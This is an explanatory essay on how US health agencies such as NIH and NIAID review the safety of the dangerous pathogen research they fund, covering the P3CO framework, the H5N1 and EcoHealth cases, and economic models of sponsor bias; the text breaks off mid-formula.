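# Conflicts of interest when government agencies review the dangerous research they fund

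## How governments fund dangerous research and decide whether it is safe to fund

Governments fund much scientific research, and a small part of it could do serious harm if an experiment went wrong or someone misused the results. The agency that funds such a study often also decides whether it is too dangerous to do. Suppose a health agency wants to know whether a bird flu virus could start spreading among people. It invites proposals, picks one and sets money aside. Someone must then decide whether the experiment is safe enough to run. In the United States, that person has usually worked for the same agency or the department above it.

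A project's sponsor is the body that funds it or carries it out. In a sponsor review, that body or a unit under the same head reviews the project's safety. The worry is that the reviewers have a conflict of interest, since their employer wants the project to go ahead. Americans argued about this with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split the commission in 1974. They have had a similar argument over pathogens since 2011, and to follow it, readers need to know who pays for the research and how grants are awarded.

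### The agencies and their two kinds of research

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the federal response to epidemics. Its main research arm, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), has a budget of $47.5 billion and gives out more than 80% of it in grants, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which is part of NIH, usually handles research on viruses and bacteria. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which is outside HHS, writes policy for the agencies that fund science but runs no grant programme of its own.

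Most of NIH's money goes to extramural research, which is done by outsiders, typically at universities and medical schools. The rest of its research is intramural, done by NIH's own scientists in its own laboratories. NIH (2024) put intramural research at $5.2 billion, or 11% of the budget. One advantage of intramural research, according to *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, is that NIH can hire people whose research closely fits the agency's aims.

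That closeness matters for safety because at least two organisations look at an experiment before it starts when NIH funds a university, but when NIH does the work itself, one organisation employs the scientist, owns the laboratory and sets up the biosafety committee. *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes these arrangements in detail. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), another HHS agency with its own laboratories, managers approve intramural pathogen projects. FDA officials told the auditors that when these managers weigh the risks, they also consider what the research could do for the agency's mission. The officials added that FDA had not refused any pathogen project because of its risks. That record is hard to interpret, because FDA's biosafety committee can send a worrying proposal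 back for changes, and FDA says it has funded none of the most worrying kinds of pathogen research, so there may have been little to refuse.

### The path of a grant

Suppose a virologist at a state university wants to find out which mutations would help a bird flu virus infect mammals. The university's institutional biosafety committee must approve the plan before NIH reviews it. Any institution that takes NIH money for work with engineered genetic material must have such a committee, and NIH officials told GAO that they would not fund a proposal that the local reviewers had not approved.

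NIH assigns the application to an institute, in this case NIAID, and to a panel of scientists. UC Davis Health's *Grants Process Overview* lists one month for this step and the next seven for peer review. Peer review has two levels. First, the panel, whose members are mostly scientists from outside the government, judges scientific and technical merit. NIH describes this assessment as "separate from, yet related to, the funding decision". The institute's advisory council then considers whether the project fits the institute's mission, according to NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process*.

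Program staff, the institute employees who manage grants in a given field, then draw up a funding plan, and the institute's director makes the final choice. Thirteen directors and acting directors, including the acting head of NIAID, described that choice in a joint statement, *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026). They say they weigh scientific merit, fit with NIH's mission, balance across the programme, the applicant's career stage, geographic balance and careful use of funds. Safety is not on this list, but NIH checks it elsewhere in the process.

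Since 2025, some awards have faced another obstacle after the institute has signed them. Jennifer Troyer, who ran the grants operation at NIH's genome institute until the end of 2025, told NPR that awards were stopped because HHS, the White House or its budget office had flagged them as unacceptable. An HHS spokeswoman said that institute directors make the final decisions. In September 2026 the White House backed away from an order that would have given the president more influence over NIH grants, but Lim, Everett and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* that the proposal could return in a new form.

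As Troyer describes them, these checks concern the administration's priorities, not biosafety. But they show that officials outside NIH can halt a grant at the last moment, and NIH's recent spending gives some idea of how much such checks can slow funding. NPR found that through early July 2026, NIH was committing its money about 42 days behind its average pace for 2021 to 2024, although staff cuts at NIH explain part of the delay.

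### Where a safety review fits in

At several points on this path, someone can ask whether the virologist's experiment is too dangerous. The university's committee has the first opportunity. NIH also tells the merit panel to look for hazards. If the panel likes the proposal, program staff go through a checklist that covers, among other things, select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the government restricts because they could severely threaten public, animal or plant health. NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved a specified group of these agents and toxins.

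The riskiest work goes through one more step. A NIAID committee examines outside proposals on potential pandemic pathogens and decides whether it must refer each one to HHS for special review, which follows a 2017 procedure called the P3CO framework. A scientist whose proposal needs this review can agree to undergo it, change or remove the risky part, or submit a new proposal.

NIAID's committee looks at proposals that the institute is already considering for funding, so by the time it meets, the project has usually impressed a panel of scientists. NIH turns down most applications, so checking only the proposals likely to be funded saves a lot of work. But it also means that the hardest safety question comes up when the institute already has reasons to want the project. The people who decide whether to refer the project also work for that institute.

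### Why a good score for merit says little about safety

It would be easy to suppose that months of expert review must settle whether an experiment is a good idea. The experts are answering a different question, however. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which applies to most research grants with deadlines since January 25, 2025, the panel considers three factors:

- the importance of the research, which each reviewer scores from 1 to 9
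- its rigor and feasibility, which each reviewer also scores from 1 to 9
- the expertise and resources behind it, which the reviewer marks as either sufficient or not.

Each reviewer uses these factors to give the project an overall score for its likely influence on its field. NIH's *Reviewer Guide* sums up the first factor, which affects the overall score most, in the question "Should it be done?" The merit panel takes this to mean how far the project would advance the field if it succeeded, whereas a biosafety officer would think of accidents.

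Judgements of scientific merit and safety can conflict. An experiment that might reveal how a deadly virus becomes contagious among mammals is important for the same reason it is dangerous, so a merit panel that does its job properly may well rank it near the top.

NIH asks merit reviewers to consider one item on hazards, namely whether the materials or procedures are "significantly hazardous to research personnel and/or the environment" and whether the applicant proposes adequate protection. Reviewers don't score this item separately, but they consider it in the overall score. Its wording fits a leaking container or an infected technician better than an epidemic in another city, and it doesn't mention the risk that someone could misuse the published method. GAO notes that reviewers may also recommend against funding research that could endanger the public. But NIH chose them for their knowledge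 of the science, and they may not know much about containment or weapons.

NIH has also moved the job of commenting on an applicant's plans for select agents from the panel's outside reviewers to its own staff. The change is modest, because those comments never counted towards the score, but it leaves slightly more of the safety work with the sponsor.

### Gain-of-function research and the H5N1 experiments

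A gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. These changes happen constantly in nature, and scientists also make them in the laboratory for many purposes. The dispute is about a small subset of this work called gain-of-function research of concern, which consists of experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent (more likely to cause severe disease), or harder to counter with vaccines and drugs.

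According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, the term "gain of function" entered public debate in 2011 because of two NIH-funded projects on H5N1, a bird flu virus. H5N1 had passed directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong in 1997, and human infections rose in the early 2000s. By one estimate, about 60% of patients died, compared with roughly 1.1% for COVID-19 in the United States. The H5N1 figure would be lower if it counted unrecorded mild cases. H5N1 did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could gain that ability.

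The researchers tested this on ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans. They genetically altered the virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets. According to GAO, the results, published in 2012, identified the types of mutation that might let H5N1 evolve in nature into an airborne virus that spreads more readily among people. Public health officials could use that information to recognise a dangerous strain early, but it might also help someone build one. The laboratories also now held a virus with an ability its natural relatives lacked.

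In October 2014, after the H5N1 dispute and several unrelated accidents in government laboratories, OSTP paused federal funding for selected gain-of-function experiments on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses while the government weighed their risks and benefits. NIAID determined which of the projects it funded were covered by the pause and sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service. The P3CO framework allowed such funding to resume in 2017 under special review. A July 2026 policy now bars federal funding for one category of this research.

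### What the research is for

Supporters of this research point out that viruses mutate whether or not anyone studies them. Scientists can wait for a dangerous strain and then fight it, or they can learn in advance which mutations to fear. Health agencies could use that knowledge to decide which natural samples are alarming and which vaccine strains to stockpile. H5N1 now infects American dairy cattle, and a list of dangerous mutations should be useful to the researchers searching its genome for changes that would help it spread between people. According to one report that GAO reviewed, some of this knowledge can be gained only through such research.

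Critics reply that drug and vaccine developers respond to strains found in nature, where a strain made in the laboratory may never arise. They also point to safer alternatives, such as universal vaccines, faster vaccine manufacture and computer modelling. The Congressional Research Service reports that some critics would allow the experiments only where no safer method could bring the same public health benefit. Critics fear the accidental or deliberate release of a virus against which people have no immunity or medicine.

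Experts disagree more about the benefits than about the risks. GAO interviewed eight specialists. Seven said that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. Seven also said that it can pose biosafety and biosecurity risks. They split four to four on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. The auditors picked the eight for their range of views, so their answers do not show how opinion divides among scientists in general, but the even split suggests that the practical benefit is hard to demonstrate. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, an HHS agency that awards contracts for vaccines and treatments against public health threats, told the auditors that it does not fund gain-of-function research.

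The harm is just as hard to measure. None of the literature in the audit identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research. One of the eight experts believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought that a laboratory accident was possible but that other origins were plausible too. Smaller accidents are also poorly recorded because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, no single repository collects reports of them. Some researchers conclude that comparing risks and benefits can't give a reliable answer here. Others respond that people in other scientific fields routinely make such comparisons with incomplete data. A reviewer has to weigh a benefit that may arrive years later, if at all, against an unlikely disaster that could be enormous, with little data on either. Because the decision depends so much on judgement,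 it matters a good deal who the reviewer is and what the reviewer's employer wants.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models, mostly with private capital, so usually no public agency sponsors them the way NIAID sponsors virus research. Governments do promote the industry for its jobs and strategic advantages, buy its products for their offices and armed forces, and sometimes sponsor AI research themselves. NIH, for example, raised its funding for machine learning and AI by $468 million between 2024 and 2025, according to NPR, though increasing biomedical grants is very different from paying for a frontier model. A government can therefore have a strong interest in the success of AI without sponsoring any particular project. If it must also keep the technology safe, it has a dual mandate, a legal or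 political duty both to promote an activity and to guard against its dangers. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mandate for nuclear power plants owned by private utilities.

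## The P3CO framework and NIH's part in reviewing its own grants

The P3CO (potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight) framework let HHS review the riskiest proposals before its agencies funded them. But the agencies, in practice NIH, chose which proposals HHS would review and decided what to do with its advice.

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely to be both highly virulent and so transmissible that it could spread widely and uncontrollably among people. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen is one that results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Viruses found in nature don't count as enhanced, however dangerous they are. The framework also exempts changes that scientists make during surveillance or vaccine development, such as breeding a strain that grows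 quickly enough for vaccine production.

These exemptions spare routine flu work a long review. For everything else, someone has to predict from the proposal what an experiment will produce.

### Who controlled each step

In the earlier example, a virologist wants to know which mutations would help a bird flu virus infect mammals. Once her proposal had impressed the merit panel and NIAID was considering funding it, a NIAID program officer checked whether it might fall under the framework. According to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a GAO audit of the framework, NIAID's committee then had to refer to HHS any research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.

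NIAID also supplied the information HHS's reviewers needed. Every project HHS has reviewed came with a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks.

HHS's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) coordinated the review group. HHS wanted the group to cover laboratory science, biosafety, biosecurity, law, ethics and public health, among other fields. It also wanted the group to hear the funding agency's perspective, and NIAID could take part in the review if asked.

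The group could recommend that NIAID fund the research, refuse it, or fund it only if the researchers changed certain experiments or added safety measures. NIAID made the final decision, wrote any conditions into the grant and checked that the researchers kept to them. The framework did not require NIAID to follow the group's advice, but NIAID had to report its decision to HHS and OSTP, so they would know if it ignored a warning.

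| Step | Who took it | How far the sponsor controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging scientific merit | A panel that NIH convened | NIH ran the process, though most panel members were outsiders |
| Spotting a proposal that might be covered | A NIAID program officer | Fully |
| Referring it to HHS | A NIAID committee | Fully |
| Supplying information for the review | NIAID | Largely |
| Weighing risks and benefits, and recommending | The HHS review group | Partly: NIAID could take part, and the group belonged to the same department |
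| Deciding whether to fund | NIAID | Fully |
| Setting and enforcing conditions | NIAID | Fully |

The department's reviewers were further removed from the grant than NIAID's committee was. In 2017 OSTP advised departments to place such reviews in offices that did not report to the head of the agency proposing to fund the research. ASPR meets that standard because it does not report to NIH, while a committee inside NIAID presumably would not. But ASPR and NIH both report to the HHS secretary, so the department's review was still a review by the sponsor.

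### The eight criteria

The review group had to recommend against any project that failed even one of eight criteria. In plain words, they were:

- independent experts have judged the research scientifically sound
- the pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic
- the potential benefits to society justify the potential risks
- no feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question more safely
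- the researchers and their institution have shown that they can work safely and respond quickly to accidents
- the researchers will communicate their results responsibly
- the type of funding allows continuing oversight
- the research is ethically justifiable.

The P3CO criteria are demanding as written, since a project with large benefits should still fail if a safer method would work equally well. But most of the criteria require judgement, and the framework sets no scale for comparing a possible vaccine with a possible pandemic, so two honest groups could apply the same criteria to the same virus and disagree.

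HHS has revealed little about how its own group used the criteria. Officials told GAO that the group evaluated each proposal against every criterion, and that it considered an institution's record of following safety rules when judging whether the institution could work safely. HHS has not published the group's reasoning on particular projects.

### Four projects

HHS lists only four projects that have gone through the review. GAO found that NIAID had referred all three of the projects reviewed by September 2022. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), another HHS agency, told GAO that it had received no requests to fund such work.

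Two of the four projects were left over from the 2014 pause. One was about how H7N9, a bird flu virus, might evolve to spread through the air, and the other was about how bird flu viruses spread among mammals. Both had passed merit review in 2013. During the pause, the researchers used the money for other work under the same awards. NIAID referred both projects to HHS in 2018, and the review group found them acceptable with changes that would raise the benefits and lower the risks. It also concluded that no safer method would work as well. NIAID released the money in 2019.

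The third referral, in 2019, involved a network of influenza research centres. HHS has given two accounts of the outcome. In an earlier version of its list, HHS wrote that the group had found part of the enhanced-pathogen work acceptable with extra safety measures, but that NIAID had chosen to spend all the money on approaches that avoided such pathogens. GAO gave much the same account in 2023. In the current version, HHS writes that the enhanced-pathogen parts were "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed" and that NIAID recommended removing them.

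These accounts may describe the same decision, since research that needs extra safeguards is in some sense unacceptable as proposed. But in the earlier account NIAID was the cautious party, giving up work that the reviewers would have allowed, whereas in the current one the reviewers objected. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without the group's reasoning.

The fourth project, which NIAID referred in 2024, consisted mainly of work on enhanced pathogens. The group found that work unacceptable, and NIAID funded none of the project. HHS does not publish details of unfunded proposals, so the public does not know what the scientists wanted to do.

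Neither version of the list suggests that the department approved whatever NIH sent it. On the current version, the group objected to two of four projects, and NIAID never funded work that the group had rejected. This is some evidence against a strong form of the conflict-of-interest argument, but it comes only from proposals that NIAID chose to refer. If the institute's interest in its own research affected the process, the effect would most likely be found among the proposals that HHS never saw.

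The nearest thing to an independent figure for how many projects should have had P3CO review comes from the 2014 pause, when NIH identified 21 projects or awards that contained affected experiments. Only two of those 21 later appeared on the P3CO list, but the two rules covered different research. The pause applied to work expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, even if the result would fall well short of a pandemic threat. The P3CO framework applied only if the result was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The government's biosecurity advisers had said in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra review.

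The list also omits any project whose applicant removed the risky experiment before referral. A total of four could therefore mean that the framework discouraged dangerous proposals, that few scientists wanted to do such work, or that NIAID missed cases.

### The argument over independence and secrecy

Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University professor and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, told a Senate subcommittee in 2022 that the arrangement involved an "inherent conflict of interest". Even a careful, honest official at NIAID would have this conflict, because the same institute promotes the research and screens it. Some critics want a new national agency to do the screening, much as Congress gave nuclear safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

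Thomas Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, asked for a milder change in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (2020). They accepted that full independence might be impractical and that the funding agency's views belonged in the review. But they wanted most of the reviewers to be free of institutional conflicts, including employment by the funding agency, its parent department or its sister agencies. The review group's chair told GAO that it consisted of HHS officials, so this would have changed its membership a great deal.

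Inglesby and Lipsitch also asked HHS to name the reviewers and publish their assessment of risks and benefits, including any dissent, before releasing money. Ordinary grant reviews stay confidential, and they accepted that because a poor choice there means only that a better project may go unfunded. A pandemic would harm people who had no part in the research, so they argued that public safety should outweigh a scientist's interest in keeping plans private. They also wanted the NIH director or the HHS secretary to sign each approval. This would make clear who was responsible, although both officials lead organisations that sponsor research.

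HHS kept the group's membership secret throughout. The group's chair told GAO that this protected members' privacy and the integrity of the review. Officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. The officials also wanted to protect applicants' intellectual property, and NIH said confidentiality let reviewers criticise proposals frankly.

The threats are a serious reason to withhold names, but they don't justify withholding everything. HHS could have described the members' qualifications, or said how many worked for NIH, without identifying anyone. NIH already publishes its selection rules for merit reviewers. GAO said the secrecy had hindered its own attempt to judge whether the group had enough technical expertise, and the public could probably learn even less.

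### What GAO found about referrals

GAO judged the framework against five standards that it also uses for nuclear safety and other fields where accidents are rare but potentially disastrous. It found shortcomings on two, transparency and the ability to perform reviews. Reviews were a problem because the department could review only what a funding agency referred, and the framework did not explain what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean "more likely than not", and others that the experiment was certain to produce an enhanced pathogen. If certainty were required, hardly any experiment would need a referral, because scientists rarely know their results in advance.

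Officials at HHS and CDC agreed that more clarity would help, but NIH officials called the criteria well defined. NIH had made every referral up to then, so the agency with the most discretion saw no need to limit it. But NIH also had the most experience applying the rule, and NIAID had told its staff in written guidance to err on the side of including doubtful cases. GAO took this guidance as a sign that the rule needed clarifying. The guidance also suggests that someone at NIAID was worried about missing cases.

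The definition of a pandemic pathogen caused a separate problem. In a draft report, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government, warned that the emphasis on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens could lead officials to overlook some dangerous research. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reported that the board wanted the definition to include pathogens that are at least moderately transmissible. An independent agency applying the 2017 definition would have run the same risk of overlooking dangerous research.

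GAO did not list independence among the framework's shortcomings, even though under its own standard overseers should be "structurally distinct and separate" from those they oversee. GAO described NIAID's internal committee as part of a procedure meant to support independent review. A committee of the funding institute does not seem to meet that standard, at least for referrals. Still, critics who cite the audit as proof of a conflict of interest go further than the auditors did.

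GAO asked HHS to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about the group's expertise and its use of the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. In March 2025 it told GAO it was still working on both requests, and by December 2025 it had done neither, according to GAO's 2026 audit. That audit also asked for regular public reports on the outcomes of agencies' risk reviews, the safety measures taken and the number of higher-risk projects supported. The agencies already gave much of this information to other federal officials. Staff at ASPR and CDC supported publishing general figures, including the number of projects agencies had turned down because of risk. Those figures would help test the critics' claim by showing how often agencies refuse research they might otherwise want. HHS again took no position on the recommendation, but promised transparency once a new policy was in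 place. By then it had suspended all the research that a May 2025 presidential order classed as dangerous gain-of-function research.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

In 2016, NIH staff left a detailed email record of one decision about whether a project needed special scrutiny. They made it during the funding pause, under the rules that came before P3CO. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the emails through a lawsuit and described them in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. The article relies heavily on critics of the research, but it quotes enough of the emails to show how the staff reached their decision.

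EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, had a five-year NIH grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses posed to people. About $160,000 a year went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In May 2016 EcoHealth reported that its partners there had already built two chimeras, which are viruses assembled from parts of different viruses. The partners had put genes from newly discovered bat coronaviruses into WIV-1, a bat virus related to the one that causes SARS. EcoHealth now wanted to test whether the chimeras could infect animal cells and mice carrying human genes. It also proposed to build similar chimeras from the MERS virus.

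Erik Stemmy, the NIAID program officer for the grant, and Jenny Greer, a grants specialist, questioned whether the pause allowed the proposed work. Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, replied that the chimeras were only SARS-like and that nobody had shown WIV-1 to infect humans. He cited an earlier experiment at an American laboratory in which the SARS virus became less infectious after receiving a WIV-1 gene. He did not mention that the same laboratory had concluded in a more recent paper that WIV-1-type viruses could infect people directly. He thought the MERS chimeras were too distant from the known human virus to be dangerous, and he promised to stop if any chimera became more harmful.

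Stemmy noticed that Daszak's letter named a biosafety committee at an American university as the overseer, although the work would take place in Wuhan. Daszak called this a clerical error and said the Wuhan institute's own committee would oversee the work.

Stemmy then asked more than a dozen NIH colleagues whether they had concerns. The review committee included several scientists in senior management at NIAID. Linda Lambert, who led its respiratory diseases branch, answered that the SARS-like work was "technically not covered by the pause". She saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS experiments, but thought Daszak had promised the right safeguards. Others agreed in brief replies. On July 7, NIH told EcoHealth that the pause did not apply, provided that the researchers would stop work and report the result if a virus showed tenfold growth.

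One committee member, Irene Glowinski, kept asking questions after the letter went out, including whether NIAID needed to approve the Wuhan laboratory's containment. Her question led Dennis Dixon, another branch chief, to ask whether a chimera with a SARS gene counted as a select agent and so needed approval from the programme that regulates those pathogens. He concluded that a single gene "should be OK" if it was not the sole cause of disease. The team did not check this with CDC, which helps run the select agent programme.

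The staff had expected the SARS-like chimeras to be no more dangerous than the original virus, but one was far more infectious in the mice than WIV-1 and at times exceeded the limit NIH had set. EcoHealth disclosed this in its fifth-year report. The research had continued after the P3CO framework replaced the pause, but the grant does not appear on HHS's list of reviewed projects. HHS suspended the grant in 2024, partly because EcoHealth had not immediately stopped the work and reported the result. It later barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years.

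Daszak and Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID at the time, have told Congress that the experiments did not meet the definition used in the pause. Ebright calls Lambert's reading a "deliberate misrepresentation" of the pause. A House subcommittee accuses Daszak, in a U.S. Congress hearing record, of playing with definitions of gain-of-function research. *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023) reports that the HHS inspector general, the department's internal auditor, also called for NIH to improve its oversight of research on potential pandemic pathogens.

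The origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, remains in dispute, and nobody has proved either that it escaped from a laboratory or that it passed naturally from animals to people. The viruses in these experiments were too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have produced it. The argument about NIH's review does not depend on where the virus came from, because the staff made their decision in 2016 with the information they had then.

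Vague definitions explain much of that decision. One rule named SARS viruses but did not make clear whether it covered SARS-like ones, and the staff were unsure how the select agent rules treated a single gene. Regulators later changed the select agent rules to cover some SARS-like chimeras, which suggests that the earlier version had a gap.

But unclear wording doesn't explain why the staff accepted so many of the grantee's assurances. An email to CDC might have settled the select agent question. The committee's senior members managed research at the institute funding the project, and accepting Daszak's account allowed the project to continue. One would expect a conflict of interest to have this effect, although haste or ignorance could have produced the same emails. Steve Massey, a bioinformatics professor who reviewed the records, blames a lack of scientific background. Nobody argues in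 the emails quoted in the article that the project was too valuable to stop, and two of the institute's own staff, Stemmy and Glowinski, raised the most persistent questions. The case is therefore strong evidence that the rule was vague, but weaker evidence of a conflict of interest.

### The mpox experiment

The P3CO framework also covered NIH's own laboratories, where a committee of officials from across NIH reviewed experiments that someone might misuse. According to GAO, NIH did not require this committee to check for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens until September 2022, almost five years after the framework began. Such a committee is broader than one drawn from a single institute, but every member works for the agency that runs the laboratory.

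In June 2024, staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee issued an interim report on what they called a risky mpox experiment at NIAID. McMorris Rodgers (2024), in *Reforming the National Institutes of Health*, cited their report when she condemned "stonewalling, deceit, and refusals to cooperate with congressional investigations". She chaired the committee, so this is one side's account of a dispute with the agency.

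Her accusation concerns NIH's honesty with Congress. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show that the experiment's reviewers were biased in judging its safety. Officials may withhold records to hide a bad decision, but also to avoid embarrassment or protect their staff.

The definitions are also hard to apply to mpox. One strain kills about 10% of the people it infects and is on the select agent list, while the strain behind the 2022 outbreak is rarely fatal and is not on the list. Under the P3CO framework, reviewers would have to predict whether a modified virus was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Reasonable experts could disagree about that, regardless of who employed them.

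McMorris Rodgers proposed limiting the directors of NIH's institutes to two five-year terms, noting that Fauci had led NIAID for 38 years. A new director might be more willing to question old projects, but would still lead both the institute that funds the research and the staff who decide which outside proposals HHS should review.

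## What kind of conflict this is and how it biases a safety review

NIAID's referral committee and the HHS review group both conducted sponsor reviews, because they worked for the department that was paying for the research. A review by the funder is still a sponsor review if the reviewers can't stop the work themselves and only advise the person who can.

Critics call it a conflict of interest when an agency reviews the dangerous research it funds. The term describes this arrangement and doesn't imply that anyone behaved badly or made a wrong decision. People also use it for several other problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing to fix another.

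### Related problems with different remedies

A reviewer who owns shares in a vaccine company, or hopes for a job with the applicant, has a personal interest in the decision. The usual remedy is recusal, in which a colleague takes her place. Recusal doesn't help much when an agency reviews research it funds, because the colleague works for the same agency and has the same institutional reasons to want the project.

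Regulatory capture is a different problem. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a doctoral dissertation on regulators that also have other jobs, describes it as a regulator starting to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Critics accused the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States, of capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. Capture requires an industry to win the regulator over, but a research agency already wanted the project enough to pay for it.

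The Minerals Management Service also had a dual mandate, because it sold drilling leases to the companies it regulated and collected revenue from them. Japan's nuclear safety agency had a similar conflict before the 2011 Fukushima meltdown, because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A dual mandate gives an agency a general reason to favour an industry. An agency that funds research also has a stake in a particular project, which its officials chose from many applications and defended in a funding plan.

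A rule can be so vague that even a reviewer with no stake in the project would misread it. That may be all that happened when NIH staff let the EcoHealth experiments go ahead in 2016. Reviewers making honest mistakes should stop some safe projects and allow some dangerous ones, whereas a conflict of interest pushes most of the mistakes in one direction. Outsiders can seldom tell from a single decision whether a vague rule or a conflict of interest caused a mistake, but they might be able to tell from a long run of published decisions.

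In one invented case, a health agency funds a bird flu experiment and its parent department's emergency office reviews it. Nobody in that office owns shares or knows the scientists. This still counts as a sponsor review because the same department, under one head, both funds and reviews the research.

Suppose a company builds a virus laboratory with its own money, and the ministry that licenses the laboratory has orders to make the country a leader in biotechnology. The ministry has a dual mandate, to regulate biotechnology and to promote it, but it does not sponsor the company's research. If it gave the company a grant for an experiment and then reviewed that experiment, it would be conducting a sponsor review.

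In the last case, an agency has agreed to fund a low-risk vaccine study. A newspaper has just embarrassed the agency over an accident elsewhere, and after a quick safety review the director cancels the study to avoid a second scandal. Like the bird flu case, this is a sponsor review, and the agency's interests have again led it to a decision that doesn't serve the public's, this time by making it too cautious. A record of refusals, such as NIAID's on the few projects it referred to HHS, therefore can't prove that an agency's interests played no part.

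### Four routes from the sponsor's interest to the decision

A sponsor's interest can affect a review even if every reviewer is honest. One reason is that officials at a funding agency get credit when research produces results and complaints when money arrives late, but rarely get credit for preventing an accident.

Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that agencies with several goals will systematically do worse on those that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals that are easier to measure. He explains, as quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), that agencies get fewer rewards for progress on hard-to-measure goals because people know little about it. This seems to fit research funding well. NIH can count its grants and the resulting papers, but nobody can count the outbreaks that its reviewers prevented. The fit is imperfect, because a laboratory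 outbreak would be very visible if someone traced it to its source. An agency may therefore get no reward for routine care and a severe punishment for one disaster, which could make it careless or timid, depending on how likely its officials think a disaster is.

*The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models officials who work hard partly to show others how able they are. In the model, having several missions weakens this incentive, especially when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is pursuing. Safety review at HHS was fuzzy in this sense, since the department published neither its reviewers' names nor their reasoning.

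Their theory explains weak effort better than it explains a lean towards approval. A reviewer with little incentive might skim a proposal, but skimming favours the project only when projects go ahead by default. This was roughly the case at the referral step, where a proposal that nobody flagged went forward without special review. The three economists also find that officials have stronger incentives when they specialise, which would support giving safety review to full-time specialists, whether they work inside the funding agency or outside it.

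Reviews can also be biased because stopping a project can look like admitting that funding it was a mistake. The official who has to explain the cancellation may be the one who chose the project. The potential embarrassment is small while the project is only a proposal, and it grows once a laboratory has hired people and bought equipment. A biased sponsor would therefore probably turn down new proposals more readily than it stops running projects. Outsiders could check this if agencies published refusals and suspensions separately.

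Reviewers may also share the field's view of the benefits. People who spend their careers on influenza usually believe that studying it is worthwhile, and they may sincerely expect more from an experiment than it will deliver. This bias has little to do with who pays them, so a new agency that hired its reviewers from the same laboratories would have it too. The agency could recruit from other fields instead, but a reviewer who knows little virology may miss the danger in a proposal.

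The remaining way a conflict can bias a review is through the sponsor's control over which projects it refers and what information it gives reviewers. A document such as the risk-benefit analysis that NIAID supplied to HHS can mislead even if nobody falsifies it. Its writers may know the benefits in detail, because the applicant has explained them at length, but know the risks only in outline.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to doubt that one investigator will look into both sides properly. Suppose an investigator must look for evidence both for and against changing a policy, and her reward depends only on the final decision. She finds good evidence for a change. If she keeps looking, she may find equally good evidence against it. The two would cancel out, the policy would stay as it was, and she would get no reward. So she has a reason to stop early. If two investigators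 each take one side, and each is rewarded when the decision goes her way, both sides get a proper search. Courts use this method when they hear a lawyer for each party.

For pathogen research, this suggests paying someone to write the case against a project and letting the funding institute write the case for it. The idea applies only in part. Officials receive their salaries whatever HHS decides, so their rewards depend less directly on the decision than rewards do in the model. The opposing side would also need comparable expertise and access to the laboratory's data, and the applicant holds much of the relevant knowledge.

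### A decision rule with numbers

A simple calculation shows how these pressures can change a decision. Let B be the benefit that society can expect from a project, p the probability that the project causes a serious accident, and H the harm that the accident would do. Society should approve the project if

B > p × H

The sponsor's calculation may differ in two places. It may gain something extra by going ahead, such as credit for results or relief from having to cancel. Call this gain r. It may also count only a share of the harm, a. The sponsor then approves if

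B + r > a × p × H

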